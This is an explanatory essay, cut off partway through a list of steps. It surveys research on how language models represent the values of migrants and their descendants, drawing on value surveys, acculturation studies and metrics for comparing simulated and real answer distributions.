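# Whether language models represent the values of migrants and diaspora communities or reduce them to one country's stereotype

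## What would it mean for a model to represent a migrant's values?

Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can answer questions, give advice and write in the voice of a person the user describes. Since the early 2020s, researchers have compared what these models write on moral and social questions with survey answers from people in different countries. Most of that work treats each person as belonging to one country. Migrants and their children and grandchildren often belong to more than one, and their values may not match the average in any of those countries. Few studies have directly examined whether language models reflect that mixture or reduce it to one country's stereotype.

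Suppose a woman born in Cologne to parents from Turkey tells a chatbot that her father is in his late seventies, lives alone and has begun to forget his medication. She mentions where her parents came from and asks what she should do. The chatbot could assume that a daughter takes her father into her own home and that a care home is a last resort, which would be a guess about Turkish norms. It could treat professional care as the ordinary choice and warn her to protect her job and her health, which would be a guess about German norms. It could combine the two by suggesting a visiting nurse on weekdays and a rota of siblings at the weekend. Or it could ignore her family background and give the advice it would give anyone, which also reflects values. Each answer might suit some woman who fits this description, but her background and her father's situation don't determine what she wants, since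 her own sister shares both and might want the opposite.

A migrant is a person who has moved to another country to live there. Migration researchers call migrants the first generation, and people born in the country of residence to at least one migrant parent the second. The father belongs to the first generation and the daughter to the second. Her country of origin is Turkey, although she didn't migrate from there herself, because the term includes the country that a person's parents or grandparents left. "Diaspora" is a looser term for a population that lives outside a country of origin and keeps some tie to it through family, language, religion or a feeling of belonging. It can include a migrant's great-grandchild and exclude a new arrival who wants nothing to do with the old country. Birthplace determines who counts as a migrant, but membership of a diaspora depends partly on how people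 see themselves. So does a mixed cultural identity, which is a sense of belonging or a set of values that draws on more than one country. The daughter may or may not have one, because acculturation, the change that follows lasting contact between cultures, can change members of the same family to different degrees.

### Playing a person and serving one

A model can have two roles in relation to this woman. The first is to play her. A sociologist testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents, or a novelist writing dialogue for a character, tells the model to answer as a woman with these characteristics, a technique known as persona prompting. The natural standard for this role is resemblance to real people. The answers should look like those that second-generation Turkish German women give, and a hundred simulated women should disagree with one another about as much as a hundred real ones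 do.

In the other role the model serves her, and resemblance is a much worse standard. The model can give good advice without predicting her views correctly, because it can ask whether her father would accept a stranger in the house, or what her siblings expect of her. An accurate estimate of what most women like her think could still be wrong for her, and she might resent the guess even if it was right. Most of the evidence still concerns models playing a person, because surveys provide real answers to compare with the model's. Results from one role may carry over to the other, but researchers need to show this each time.

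In either role, a model draws on what it learned in two broad stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust billions of numerical weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The model can pick up values at this stage without anyone deliberately putting them in. If most of the passages about Turkish fathers and daughters in the collection were about duty, duty would become the likely continuation. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings of its answers or written principles, so that it behaves like an assistant. This stage also brings in the preferences of the raters and of whoever wrote the principles. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examined an Anthropic model that had learned mostly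 from English text. Its raters were mainly North Americans, though some of its written principles encouraged perspectives from outside the United States. A model's default answer is the one it gives when it knows nothing about the user or the person it should play, and both stages shape it.

### The surveys behind the comparison

We can only say that an answer misses a group's values if we know what the group thinks. Researchers mostly learn this from value surveys, which ask samples of people in many countries the same questions about their beliefs and priorities. The World Values Survey has run in waves since the early 1980s. For each wave, a team of social scientists writes a master questionnaire in English, and local teams translate it and survey a representative sample of at least 1,200 adults per country. The most recent complete wave, combined with data from a sister project, the European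 Values Study, covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, interviewed between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page lists it as planned for 2024 to 2026.

The European Social Survey (ESS) has a narrower reach but is better suited to studying migrants. It has run every two years since 2002, and 39 countries have taken part at least once, with a target of at least 1,500 effective respondents in all but the smaller ones, according to the survey's *Prospectus* (2024). It covers people aged 15 and over in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship, language or legal status, according to the survey catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). The *ESS Round 11 Source Questionnaire* (2024) includes questions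 on citizenship, country of birth, year of arrival, languages spoken at home and each parent's birthplace. Researchers can use the answers to identify both the father in Cologne and his daughter, and to distinguish her from a neighbour whose parents were born in Germany.

Neither survey is designed around migrants, though. National teams for the European Social Survey translate the questionnaire into any language that at least five per cent of a country's population speak as a first language, so people who speak only a smaller language are likely to be left out. The number of migrants sampled is also a limit. The catalogue entry for IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) records that 268 of the 2,596 respondents in the 2017 American sample (10.3 per cent) said they were immigrants, and those 268 have to represent every country of origin. Because the sample includes immigrants, a "national average"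 already reflects their answers as well as those of people without a migration history.

Many studies of language models summarize these survey data with a cultural map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which gives each country a point on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. *WVS Cultural Map* also links self-expression to how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives, while *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) puts strong ties between parents and children, along with deference to authority,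 at the traditional end of the first axis. The daughter's question therefore bears on both axes. However, none of the ten survey questions used to place a country on the map is about the care of parents, so her view on that would have to be inferred from her views on God, abortion, national pride and the like.

### Two founding studies

Durmus and colleagues established the usual method for comparing a model with whole countries. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to every option and compared these probabilities with the shares of a country's respondents who chose each option. They measured the gap between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the distributions are identical.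 Their alignment score was one minus this distance, averaged over all the questions.

When the prompt named no country, the model's answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also much more lopsided than human answers. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. Among people surveyed, 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.67 per cent of Turks and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

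The researchers then asked the model "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" for each of six countries. By the overall score, its answers moved towards those of the country named, but the results on single questions were less reassuring. About 31 per cent of Russians, and about as many Americans, called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that option a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when the prompt named Russia, with a justification that appealed to traditional family values and Orthodox morality. The option "morally acceptable", which 42.1 per cent of Russians had chosen, got 0.5 per cent. Naming Russia moved the answer in the right direction but far beyond the share of Russians who held that view, roughly as one would expect if the model had learned an association with Russia rather than the range of opinion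 there.

Another of their examples, which resembles the case of the woman in Cologne, concerns whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protest. When the prompt was in English and asked about someone from Turkey, the model chose government restriction and explained that deference to authority was still common there. When the same question was in Turkish and named no country, the model chose free speech and called it a fundamental right. In the survey, 57 per cent of Turkish respondents chose restriction. This is one question put to one model from 2023, and it concerns a national population rather than migrants, but it suggests that a user who writes in Turkish and a user who mentions Turkish parents in English might get answers based on quite different assumptions.

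Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed language models on the value map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The revised version of their study covers five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024, so its results do not describe current systems. They asked each model the ten map questions, first in the role of an "average human being" and then as a person from each of 107 countries and territories, and averaged the answers over ten wordings of the role (one for GPT-3). They plotted the answers as a point on the map and measured the misfit as the straight-line distance from that point to a country's real position. When no country was named, GPT-4o's point was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values.

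| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries and territories that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming a country reduced the distance on average. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. A country label therefore doesn't reliably bring a model's answers closer to those of the people named. Tao and colleagues also caution that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it does in everyday conversations, so these distances may not show how well it would advise someone.

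The prompt told the model to be an "average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", or the equivalent for another country. It had separate slots for birthplace and residence, but the researchers always filled both with the same country, so no role described a migrant. Changing one word would have described the father, who was born in Turkey and lives in Germany. The second generation needs a further slot, for the parents, because "Born in Germany and living in Germany" is equally true of the daughter and of her neighbour with four German grandparents. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a later study of attitudes to mental health, quotes the same wording with China in both places.

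More detailed personas do not automatically fix this. In *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) had GPT-3.5 simulate 7,286 real participants from 15 countries in an experiment on persuasive news articles. Each prompt was a half-completed questionnaire with the participant's demographic details and sense of being disadvantaged. They checked whether differences between countries ran in the same direction in the simulated and real responses. The directions matched 51 per cent of the time, about chance, when the prompt omitted the country of residence, and 70 per cent when it included it. Translating the prompt into the participant's native language reduced the agreement. The study conveyed nationality through residence or language and did not examine migrants separately, so a Turkish-born participant living in Austria would have counted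 as an Austrian case.

Researchers place a country on the value map by averaging the positions of its individual respondents. They could do the same for second-generation Turkish Germans if the surveys included enough of them. Even that average would hide a lot, because the map's two axes capture only 39 per cent of the variation in answers to the ten questions.

### What a model might do with her

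Suppose 80 per cent of people in Turkey, 30 per cent of people in Germany and 55 per cent of second-generation Turkish Germans agree that adult children should take an ageing parent into their home. These numbers are invented. A researcher asks a model to play a hundred second-generation Turkish German women, who differ in age, schooling and religiousness the way real ones do. Broadly, five things could happen.

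1. Reduction to the country of origin: about 80 of the hundred agree. The word "Turkish" has outweighed a lifetime in Cologne.
2. Reduction to the country of residence: about 30 agree, and the parents' migration has made no difference.
3. Reversion to the default answer: the hundred women answer as the model does when the prompt describes nobody. This can be hard to tell from reduction to residence. GPT-4o's default lay so close to Finland and Switzerland on the value map that, for a migrant living in either country, the two would look nearly the same.
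4. A blend without individual variation: all hundred women give the same lukewarm answer, halfway between the two countries. Their average could be exactly right while the disagreement among real women has vanished, a case of what researchers call flattening. A study that compares only averages would score it as a success.
5. A faithful spread: about 55 agree and 45 do not, and those who agree are the kinds of women who agree in real surveys. When the model advises one woman instead of playing a hundred, the counterpart is a reply that leaves room for her to be any of them, and that asks her where the advice depends on it.

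## What do surveys show about the values of migrants and their descendants?

The example of the hundred women used invented percentages, which put second-generation Turkish Germans exactly halfway between Turkey and Germany. In surveys, the values of real migrants also tend to fall between those of their country of origin and the country they live in, though often not at the midpoint. Where they fall depends on the subject of the question, the generation, how many people from the same country live nearby and, most of all, the individual.

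### Berry's two questions

Most research on acculturation starts from a model by the psychologist John Berry, who set out its best-known version in 1997. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst (2021), in *Revisiting the Integration Hypothesis*, call it the most influential in the field. It rests on two questions that migrants and their children face. Do they keep their heritage culture? And do they take part in the culture of the country where they live? Answering yes or no to each gives four possible "strategies":

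| | Takes part in the new culture | Does not take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the heritage culture** | Integration (or biculturalism) | Separation |
| **Gives it up** | Assimilation | Marginalisation |

If the daughter in Cologne speaks Turkish with her father, follows Turkish politics and has mostly German friends, Berry would call that integration. Politicians often use the same word for something closer to assimilation.

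*A Meta-Analysis of Acculturation and Enculturation* (2021) pooled 255 publications and supported treating migrants' ties to their heritage culture and to their new culture as two separate dimensions. On this view, a migrant from Turkey can move towards German culture without moving away from Turkish culture. *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?* (Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain, 2016), a small study of British Bangladeshis, illustrates the pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had migrated from Bangladesh scored 5.85 for identification with their heritage culture and 4.51 for identification with British culture. The second generation scored much higher for British culture, at 5.27, and still scored 5.32 for their heritage culture.

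Migrants' Twitter posts offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *Home and destination attachment*, Kim, Sîrbu and colleagues (2021) inferred users' nationality and residence from where they and their friends tweeted. They assigned a hashtag to a country if the non-migrants who used it came mostly from there. For each of 3,226 migrants, they calculated the share of hashtags that belonged to the country of origin and the share that belonged to the country of residence. These shares averaged 5.1 and 3.4 per cent, compared with 3.8 and 2.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the hashtags at random. On average, then, more than nine tenths of a migrant's hashtags belonged to neither country. The correlation between the two shares was only −0.13, and some of that negative correlation arises because both are shares of the same total.

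Language made more of a difference. Migrants who tweeted almost entirely in the language of their country of residence gave that country slightly more attention than their country of origin (4.1 against 3.4 per cent). Those who hardly used that language gave much more attention to their country of origin (7.2 against 1.9 per cent). But hashtags measure what people pay attention to, which isn't the same as what they value. Kim and colleagues also built their sample outwards from users who had tweeted from Italy, and they say their findings don't generalise.

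### Trouble with the four strategies

Critics have mostly objected to the four types of person, which don't necessarily follow from the two dimensions. Marginalisation is the weakest type. In the studies Bierwiaczonek and Kunst pooled, which followed migrants over time, 69.45 per cent of participants were classified as integrated, 17.18 per cent as separated, 9.60 per cent as assimilated and 3.73 per cent as marginalised. These shares depend on splitting each scale at its midpoint, which tends to produce unequal groups. Even so, it is hard to give much weight to a type that so few people belong to.

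The psychologist Floyd Rudmin criticized the fourfold scheme on conceptual and statistical grounds in 2003. In *Rethinking the Concept of Acculturation* (2010), Seth Schwartz and colleagues also doubted that many people reject both cultures, and argued that a migrant's practices, values and identifications can change separately. This matters for judging a model because someone can speak only German at home, feel Turkish, and hold views on marriage that neither fact would predict.

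A bigger dispute concerns the "integration hypothesis", the claim that people who engage with both cultures fare best, psychologically and socially. An influential 2013 meta-analysis by Nguyen and Benet-Martínez, covering 83 studies and 23,197 participants, reported a correlation of .50 between engaging with both cultures and faring well, but it used an unusual statistic that can be far larger than the average of the studies' results. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst reanalysed the data with the ordinary weighted average and got .09, which means that integration accounts for less than one per cent of the variation in how well people were doing.

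They then pooled 19 longitudinal studies with 6,791 participants to see whether a person's strategy at one time predicted how they were doing later. The effects of integration were close to zero, positive at some intervals and negative at others. The largest effect was that separation predicted somewhat poorer social functioning (standardised coefficient −0.13). However, only three of the 19 samples consisted of adult migrants. The rest were international students, children and adolescents.

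*Critical Evaluation of the Role of Engaging in Both the Heritage Culture* defends Berry's position, arguing that the reanalysis underestimates the correlation and that the longitudinal results don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Abu-Rayya, Berry and colleagues, in *Evaluating the integration hypothesis*, returned to a large international study of immigrant youth and again found the integrated group doing best. On the other hand, *Down the rabbit hole* (2024) treats the weak effects as a major challenge to acculturation theory. It seems that any benefit is small and that nobody has shown which way the causation runs. An assistant that nudged the daughter towards balancing both cultures, on the grounds that balance is healthy, would be relying on weak evidence.

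The strategies describe how people relate to two cultures, but we need value surveys to learn what they think about God, taxes or care homes.

### Does birthplace or residence matter more?

Rudnev (2013), in *Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment*, found that migrants' values do not mostly reflect their country of birth. Rudnev had expected the opposite, because a long tradition in social science holds that people form their basic values by early adulthood and change them little afterwards.

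Rudnev used five rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2010, to study 11,220 respondents who had been born in one participating country and lived in another. The survey asks people how closely they resemble 21 briefly described characters, a method the psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised to measure priorities such as tradition, security and independence. Rudnev also built a rough version of the self-expression axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map from five other questions. His statistical model groups migrants by both country of birth and country of residence, and estimates how much of the variation in their values is associated with each. Both accounted for some of the variation, but country of residence accounted for more. The values common in the country of residence also predicted migrants' own values better than those common in the country of birth.

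The sample is unusual, though, because everyone in it had moved from one surveyed country to another. It includes 590 people born in Turkey but nobody born in Morocco or Bangladesh. Anyone who lived outside their country of birth counted as a migrant, even if they had arrived as a baby. The largest group by far, 2,376 people, was born in Russia, and 1,114 respondents lived in Estonia, where most migrants in a similar sample came from Russia. Many of those who moved from Russia to Estonia presumably did so while both were part of the Soviet Union, a rather different experience from moving from Turkey to Germany.

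Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, used earlier rounds of the same survey to study a narrower question. They looked at how strongly 6,249 immigrants in 32 countries agreed, on a five-point scale, that "the government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels". After controlling for what people living in the same country had in common, they tested whether the remaining differences between immigrants followed opinion in their countries of birth.

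An immigrant's own support was 0.34 points higher for each one-point increase in average support in their country of birth. One point is well over half the distance between the European extremes. If two migrants in Germany had similar jobs, incomes and schooling, but average support in their countries of birth differed by one point, we'd expect their own support to differ by about a third of a point. This finding is compatible with Rudnev's result but doesn't confirm it, because the method removes the influence of the country of residence before the comparison starts.

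People may not act on their survey answers, so the two economists also looked at votes. Immigrants from countries with strong support for redistribution were more likely to vote for parties whose native voters favoured it. The economists also mention research with similar methods that found some influence of the country of origin on trust, fertility and household living arrangements, which is about as close as this literature comes to the daughter's question.

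The 0.34 is an average, and the figure varied widely between groups. It was 0.48 for immigrants who had been in the country for 20 years or less and 0.26 for those who had stayed longer. It was 0.68 where an immigrant's compatriots made up a relatively large share of the local population and 0.19 where they made up a small share. A Turkish migrant in a country with a large Turkish population is therefore likely to be closer to opinion in Turkey than one in a country with hardly any Turks. A prompt that gives only the two country names leaves out the size of the community.

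In their main analysis, opinion in the country of birth and 96 control variables, including age, education, income, work, religion, length of stay and country of residence, together accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in immigrants' answers. This figure gets little attention, though it seems to be the most important of their results for judging a model. Some of the remaining variation is the noise found in any single survey question, but a good deal of it must be disagreement between people with the same recorded characteristics.

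### Some values move further than others

Inglehart and Norris (2009), in *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures*, provide the best-known evidence that migrants' values fall between those of their origin and destination societies. They pooled World Values Survey and European Values Study data from 1981 to 2007, covering 20 countries where Muslims are the largest religious group and 22 Western countries. They compared Muslims in the first group of countries with Muslims and Christians in the second on four scales from 0 to 100. They summarize Muslims in the West as falling roughly midway between the other two groups. The averages are less uniform, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from their figures.

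| Scale | Muslims in Islamic countries | Muslims in Western countries | Christians in Western countries | Share of the gap crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 82.5 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 32% |
| Democratic values | 70.8 | 75.4 | 81.3 | 44% |
| Sexual liberalisation | 23.6 | 37.1 | 50.4 | 50% |
| Gender equality | 57.0 | 75.3 | 82.2 | 73% |

The sexual liberalisation scale covers abortion, divorce and homosexuality. The gender scale asks whether men make better political leaders than women, have more right to scarce jobs and have more need of university. Inglehart and Norris had predicted that religion and gender roles, which people learn early, would resist change, and that political views would adapt more easily. Religion did resist change, but on gender roles, which dominate European arguments about Muslim integration, Muslims in the West were much closer to their Christian neighbours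 than to Muslims in Islamic countries. A language model would miss this if it applied one rate of change to all values, or if it learned which values are hard to change from newspaper debates.

The exact percentages are only a rough guide because of how the study defines its groups. It identifies "migrants" by religion and place of residence, so they include Muslims born in the West. It compares them with an average over countries as different as Saudi Arabia, Mali and Indonesia, which may be a poor baseline for migrants from any one country. Turkey, for example, has a secular constitution, and its values may have been closer to Germany's before a Turkish family ever moved to Cologne. The Western comparison group consists of Christians and leaves out people with no religion, so the gap in religious values between Muslims and Western populations as a whole is probably wider than the table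 shows.

Young Muslims in the West (aged 18 to 29) were more tolerant on sexual matters than older ones, but the difference between young and old was greater among Western Christians. The gap between Muslims and Christians was therefore wider among the young, both on sexual matters and on religion. The children of migrants may not converge steadily on the majority's values, because those values also change.

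### Parents and children

The most detailed comparison of generations comes from the study of British Bangladeshis mentioned earlier. Between 2012 and 2014, Mesoudi and colleagues gave psychological tests to 286 people in East London: 108 who had grown up in Bangladesh until at least age 14, 79 who had grown up in Britain with two Bangladeshi-raised parents, and 99 whose parents had grown up in Britain. The tests covered how people see themselves in relation to others and how they explain behaviour. Psychologists have reported differences between countries on all of these topics, though they are not quite the ones the World Values Survey covers. The table gives the averages on scales from 1 to 7. The figures for closeness come from *Correction* (Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain, 2018), because the original article had swapped two of them.

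| Measure | First generation | Second generation | Non-migrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism | 6.29 | 5.93 | 5.45 |
| Closeness to the most important other person | 4.93 | 4.84 | 4.18 |
| Explaining behaviour by circumstances | 5.16 | 4.87 | 4.38 |
| Explaining behaviour by character | 4.94 | 5.14 | 5.27 |
| Individualism | 5.25 | 5.13 | 4.98 |

The second generation's average score on collectivism, the tendency to define oneself through one's ties and duties to others, was about two fifths of the way from the migrants' score to that of their non-migrant British neighbours. Their closeness scores were almost the same as the migrants'. They were nearer to the non-migrants in how much they explained behaviour by character, though the groups differed little on this measure. Three other tests, which involved grouping objects, drawing a landscape and rating oneself against others, showed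 no clear differences between the groups in the basic comparison.

The last row shows that Bangladeshi migrants scored slightly higher on individualism than their British neighbours, contrary to the stereotype of an individualist West and a collectivist East. It is unclear from the simple comparison whether this difference is real, but it held up in an exploratory analysis that allowed for occupation and use of newspapers and magazines. Either way, there is no sign of the large gap in the opposite direction that the stereotype implies. The migrants valued both their obligations to family and their independence.

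Mesoudi and colleagues attribute the different speeds to where people learn each trait. People who saw more family members and were more religious tended to be more collectivist, which suggests that people learn collectivism partly at home. A set of influences outside the family, such as schooling and the media, best predicted how individualist people were. On this view, what people learn from their parents lasts longer than what they learn from friends, schools and television. This might also help explain the surprising result on gender equality, if people learn about the roles of men and women as much from schools and workplaces as from their parents, though neither study tested that.

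The researchers recruited a small sample through local schools, community groups and personal contacts, so it doesn't represent British Bangladeshis as a whole. They also didn't match parents with their own children. The second generation and the non-migrants differed by about half a point on collectivism, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average, was 0.66 in one group and 0.77 in the other. The groups therefore overlap heavily, and many non-migrants were more collectivist than many second-generation Bangladeshis.

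Luttmer and Singhal studied the second generation on a larger scale, with 4,632 people who lived in the country where they were born and had at least one parent from another country in the survey. A one-point difference in support for redistribution between the parents' countries of birth went with a 0.23-point difference in these people's own support, about two thirds of the effect for immigrants themselves. The weaker effect may be largely the result of mixed marriages, rather than of the old country's influence fading over a generation. Most of the group had one immigrant parent and one native parent, and only 23 per cent had two parents from the same foreign country, as the daughter in Cologne does. For that 23 per cent the estimate is about 0.34, the same as for immigrants, while for the rest it is 0.17. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it may be an accident of the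 sample. A prompt that mentions only "a second-generation immigrant" would leave out whether both parents came from the same country.

There is less evidence on age at arrival. Among the first-generation Bangladeshis, who had migrated at an average age of 21.6, those who arrived older were more collectivist, but the other tests found no effect of age at arrival. Collectivism also declined slightly with time in Britain. Childhood therefore seems to influence migrants' values without fully determining them.

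### Who leaves, and which country they remember

All of these studies compare different people at one time, and none follows the same people from before they left. Migrants may therefore have changed little and may already have been unusual before they left.

Inglehart and Norris think it rather likely that people who migrate tend to be those who sympathise with Western culture or have the education that makes moving easier. Migrants' values might then fall between those of their origin and destination countries on the day they arrive. The same problem affects Rudnev's conclusion. If people who like the way Swedes live tend to move to Sweden, migrants there will resemble Swedes, and the country of residence will seem to have a strong influence even if nobody's values have changed.

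Luttmer and Singhal deal with selection more thoroughly than the others. They point out that if supporters of redistribution from every country gathered in the same generous welfare states, birthplace would not predict migrants' views, but it did. They were more worried about economic selection, in which countries with strong support for redistribution happen to send out people who stand to gain from it. They therefore added controls for income, occupation, industry, region and parents' education, up to 459 variables, and the estimate fell only from 0.34 to 0.29. They also argue that the second generation shows the effect even though it never chose to migrate. This is some evidence against selection, but the parents did choose to migrate and may have passed on whatever made them want to leave.

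People who emigrate may already have differed from the average person in their home country before they left. Researchers who want to explain how values change need to control for this selection, but anyone judging a language model should take it into account. A model asked to play a Turkish woman who arrived in Germany last week should not simply reproduce the average values of people in Turkey.

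A second complication is that the country of origin changes after people leave. People often claim that some diasporas preserve the norms their country had when they left, and end up more traditional than the people who stayed. The daughter's father may be thinking of Turkey as it was when he left.

The evidence doesn't settle whether migrants keep old norms while their home country changes. Inglehart and Norris note that English-speaking countries still share values with Britain, and Latin American countries with Spain and Portugal, centuries after colonisation. This shows that values can last, but the surveys found a resemblance to Britain and Spain as they are now, which we wouldn't see if the settlers had kept the old norms. Their main results also count against the claim as a general rule, since Muslims in the West were more liberal than Muslims in Islamic countries on all four scales.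 A particular community could still be an exception, and averages over 20 countries and 26 years would hide it.

The fall in Luttmer and Singhal's estimate from 0.48 to 0.26 among immigrants who had lived in their new country for more than 20 years may show that migrants adapt, but it could also reflect changes in their countries of birth. The study compared immigrants with recent opinion in those countries, so migrants who kept the views of the 1970s would also match it less well if opinion there had since shifted. Luttmer and Singhal mention this possibility in a footnote. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing migrants with people of their own generation who stayed behind, both at the time of departure and now. Until someone does this for a given group, it is risky to use today's survey average as the "origin" against which to measure an elderly migrant.

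### One person, two answers

Research on frame switching suggests that some people have more than one way of responding, and that the situation affects which one they use. This calls into question our earlier assumption that each person has one set of values for a survey to find.

In the classic experiments, reported in *Multicultural Minds* (2000), Hong, Morris and colleagues worked with students in Hong Kong who had grown up with both Chinese and Western influences. They showed the students pictures of either American symbols, such as the flag, or Chinese ones, such as a dragon. The students then explained why one fish in a drawing was swimming ahead of a group. An explanation can appeal to the fish itself (it is leading the others) or to the group (they are chasing it). Students who had seen Chinese symbols gave more weight to the group. Mesoudi and colleagues tested the same contrast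 between character and circumstances in London, but here it appeared within one population, depending on which pictures the students had seen. However, these students weren't migrants, and interpreting a drawing of fish is quite different from holding a view on divorce.

The same cue could push two people with identical backgrounds in opposite directions. In a 2002 experiment by Benet-Martínez and colleagues, Chinese Americans who saw their two cultural identities as compatible shifted towards the culture in the pictures, while those who saw them as opposed shifted away from it. Benet-Martínez and Haritatos (2005) then studied how far Chinese Americans feel that their two identities fit together, which they call bicultural identity integration. They found that it has two largely independent parts, distance (whether the person keeps the identities apart or blends them) and conflict (whether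 the person feels torn between them).

These experiments provide uncertain support for frame switching. They are priming studies, in which a brief and seemingly irrelevant cue changes a later judgement, and many well-known priming results have failed to replicate. The first *Many Labs* project, published by Klein and colleagues in 2014, repeated 13 psychological experiments with 36 groups of participants. One of these experiments had reported that seeing an American flag made Americans more conservative, but the effect did not reappear. That experiment concerned political opinions rather than two cultures in one person, so its failure to replicate doesn't refute frame switching, but it used the same sort of cue. The 2002 experiment is also weaker support than it might seem, because its team included some of the original researchers.

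The idea that people answer differently in different settings doesn't depend on the findings about fish or flags. The daughter may well give different but sincere answers about care homes to a German interviewer at her front door and to her aunt in Turkish. A survey would record only the answer she gave the interviewer.

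## How can one tell whether a model has reduced a mixed identity to one country?

For most migrant groups, surveys are still the best standard we have for judging a model, even if the daughter would answer her aunt differently from an interviewer. A simple way to use them is to work out how far the migrants' average answer lies along the line from the country of origin to the country of residence. For one survey question, let O be the average answer in the country of origin, R the average in the country of residence and M the migrants' own average. Then:

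position = (M − O) / (R − O)

The position is 0 if migrants on average answer like people in the country of origin and 1 if they answer like people in the country of residence. The "share of the gap crossed" in Inglehart and Norris's comparison of Muslims and Christians is the same calculation.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable it is to move an ageing parent into a care home. The average answer is 3 in Turkey, 7 in Germany and 5.5 among second-generation Turkish German women, whose answers have a standard deviation of 2.4. The women's average is (5.5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.625 of the way from the Turkish average to the German one.

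A researcher then asks three models to play several hundred of these women each. Model A's women average 3.4, a position of 0.1, so the model has almost reduced them to their country of origin. Model B's women average 2, a position of −0.25. They object to care homes more than people in Turkey do, which makes them a caricature of the country of origin. Model C's average of 5.5 is exactly right, but the standard deviation is only 0.5, so nearly all of its women answer 5 or 6. Model C has flattened the group, which can't be detected from the position.

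A model's answers should match the position of real migrants, even if that position is below 0 or above 1. If a diaspora has kept norms that its country of origin has since dropped, for example, its members might score −0.25 in a real survey.

The measure works badly for questions on which the two countries barely differ. If their averages were 5 and 5.4 instead of 3 and 7, a change of 0.2 points in the migrants' average would move them half the distance between the two countries. Averaging positions over several questions can also hide a model's errors. On Inglehart and Norris's four scales, the real positions of Muslims in the West range from 0.32 to 0.73 but average almost exactly 0.5, so a model that put them at 0.5 on every scale would seem nearly perfect if only the averages were compared.

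### The same average from different people

Model C's error shows up in the standard deviation, but a group's answers can also vary widely in the wrong way. If half of the simulated women answer 3 and the other half answer 7, their average is 5, the same as if every woman had answered 5. Each woman in the divided group gives either the average Turkish answer or the average German one. A model could produce this pattern by applying a Turkish stereotype to some women and a German stereotype to the others. Judged by the average, it would seem to represent a mixed cultural identity, even though it had reduced each woman to one country.

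Comparing whole distributions of answers is therefore safer. *The Effect of Age at Arrival* (2026) does this for real immigrants in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether a young child suffers if the mother works. It uses the total variation distance, which is calculated by taking the absolute difference between the two groups' shares for each answer, adding these differences up and halving the total. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. It is 1 between the women who answer 3 or 7 and the women who all answer 5, even though the two groups have the same average.

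This distance ignores the order of the answers, so a group of 4s and a group of 10s are equally far from a group of 5s. The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order by measuring how many points the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Two peaks aren't necessarily wrong, since real second-generation women might be divided into two camps, which can only be checked against their own answers.

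How researchers ask questions may also partly explain a lack of variation. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had models including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash simulate panels of up to 500 Americans or Germans, with no information about migration. When the simulated people had to tick every option that applied to them, 66 of 128 options, counted across models and surveys, got no ticks. In two of the five models' panels, no simulated American reported visiting an emergency room, compared with 22.1 per cent of real respondents. When the same simulated people instead gave a probability for each option, no option had a result of zero.

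The simulated people had not necessarily become more varied, because a model can give an option a probability of 20 per cent and still never choose it. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, though the results count against the usual way of validating such panels.

### Measuring the differences between countries

The position depends on three averages from the survey, and a model may get the two countries wrong before it simulates a migrant. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step measure of whether simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do.

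1. For each question, find the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer.
2. Average these shares over all the countries, giving each country equal weight.
3. Calculate how far each country's distribution lies from that average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used).
4. Average the results over all countries and questions. This gives the cultural divergence, or CD.

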